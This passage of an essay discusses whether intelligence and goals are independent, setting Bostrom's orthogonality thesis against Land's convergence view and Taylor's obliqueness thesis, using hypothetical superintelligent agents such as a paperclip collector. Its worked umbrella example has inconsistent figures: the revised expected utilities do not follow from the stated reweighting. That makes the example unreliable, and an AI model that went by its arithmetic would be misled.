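The 2026 essay's author also holds that a universe full of paperclips would be worthless, while one organised around growing intelligence could create new value. When a reader asked what "value" meant, the author replied, perhaps half in jest, that such a universe contains things that the most intelligent agent available finds interesting. By that definition, the collector's universe would be full of value if the collector were the most intelligent agent in it and found paperclips interesting.

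Even if Land's prediction is bad news for human beings, that is no evidence against it. He is right about this, and his critics sometimes forget it.

### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor agrees with Land that intelligence and goals aren't independent, but doesn't think that all goals converge on one. Her *obliqueness thesis* is named after angles on the same graph as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If goals were orthogonal to intelligence, a mind could become more intelligent without any tendency to change what it wants. If they were "diagonal", all minds would approach the same goals as they became more intelligent. Taylor thinks the truth is at an angle between the two, because minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed.

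Her target is the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which an intelligent agent with a strange goal is no harder to make than one with an ordinary goal, apart from any difficulty in computing how to achieve it. Her main argument starts from the ideals of Bayesian belief and von Neumann–Morgenstern preference:

1. Nobody with limited computing power can fully meet these ideals in a complicated world.
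2. So unintelligent agents tend to have beliefs and preferences that are far from ideal.
3. Very intelligent agents tend to come closer, because otherwise others could exploit them with money pumps.
4. So what an agent's values are like depends partly on how intelligent it is.

The same ideals count against Land, since they leave the utility function open even for a perfect reasoner.

Thornley and Bales have already given reasons to doubt the third step, at least for completeness and continuity. Even if we grant that step, the argument concerns the pattern of an agent's preferences, not their content. As with Smith's argument, the collector and the saint could both become perfectly consistent without coming any closer to agreement.

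Taylor can reply that the pattern is part of what we mean by a goal. A commenter on Arbital develops this thought by asking whether an arbitrarily powerful agent could have circular preferences, or the goal of maximising phlogiston. Defenders of orthogonality say that circular preferences don't count as goals. But there may be other such restrictions that an agent discovers only when it understands the world better, and the commenter thinks the orthogonality thesis is probably false if "goal" covers everything we can't yet exclude. A reader of Taylor's post agreed that there may be restrictions beyond the axioms, but someone still has to find them.

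Her next argument is that we can exchange beliefs for values without changing any choice. Suppose Nora thinks rain has a probability of one half, and is deciding whether to take her umbrella. We can double the weight she gives to rain relative to dry weather, which raises its probability to two thirds, and halve all her utilities for what happens in the rain:

| | Utility in rain | Utility in the dry | Expected utility |
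|---|---|---|---|
| Original: take the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Original: leave it | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Revised: take the umbrella | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Revised: leave it | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |

Every expected utility has fallen by a third, so Nora makes the same choice. Taylor reasons that if Nora's behaviour doesn't reveal which parts of it come from her beliefs and which from her values, and beliefs clearly depend on intelligence, then values probably do too. Taylor considers this argument weaker than her first, and it does have a gap. When Nora hears a forecast, we can update the probabilities in either description without changing its utilities, and the two descriptions will still agree about what she should do. So there are two ways to separate her beliefs from her values, but learning doesn't change her values in either.

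Taylor's argument from changing concepts is more convincing. Someone with a plan of a house might discover that the house has more rooms than the plan shows, connected in different ways. She can match the plan to the house only by stretching it, and she could stretch it in several ways. Taylor thinks the same happens to values when a mind's picture of the world changes. We could look for the translation that distorts the old values least, but we would need a measure of distortion, and Taylor thinks choosing one is more a matter of preference than of reason.

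Another participant replied that there may be a general method for carrying values from any picture of the world to any other, and that researchers' failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. Taylor accepts that a good method would change her mind. Even without one, the argument applies only where the old values don't settle the choice, which is true for phlogiston but apparently not for Nora's sister.

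She also notes that people who think hard about ethics often come to treat similar cases alike, as the philosopher Peter Singer does when he rejects much of ordinary morality. This is hard to describe as learning new facts about a fixed goal. But those people may have wanted to be fair or consistent from the start. A collector with no such wish could notice every similarity between a villager and itself and still take the pump.

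Human beings are probably the best case for Taylor's view. Talking and reading change what people want as well as what they believe, and someone can switch between calling himself selfish and altruistic while behaving much the same. Taylor acknowledges that this doesn't show a superintelligent machine would be equally muddled, and most of her critics have machines in mind. One critic thought a well-designed agent could stop its parts from taking over, so almost any coherent goal could survive as the agent became more intelligent. He put the angle between intelligence and values at about 60 degrees. Taylor guessed three degrees, very close to Land's position, though she said it was unclear what the angle measured.
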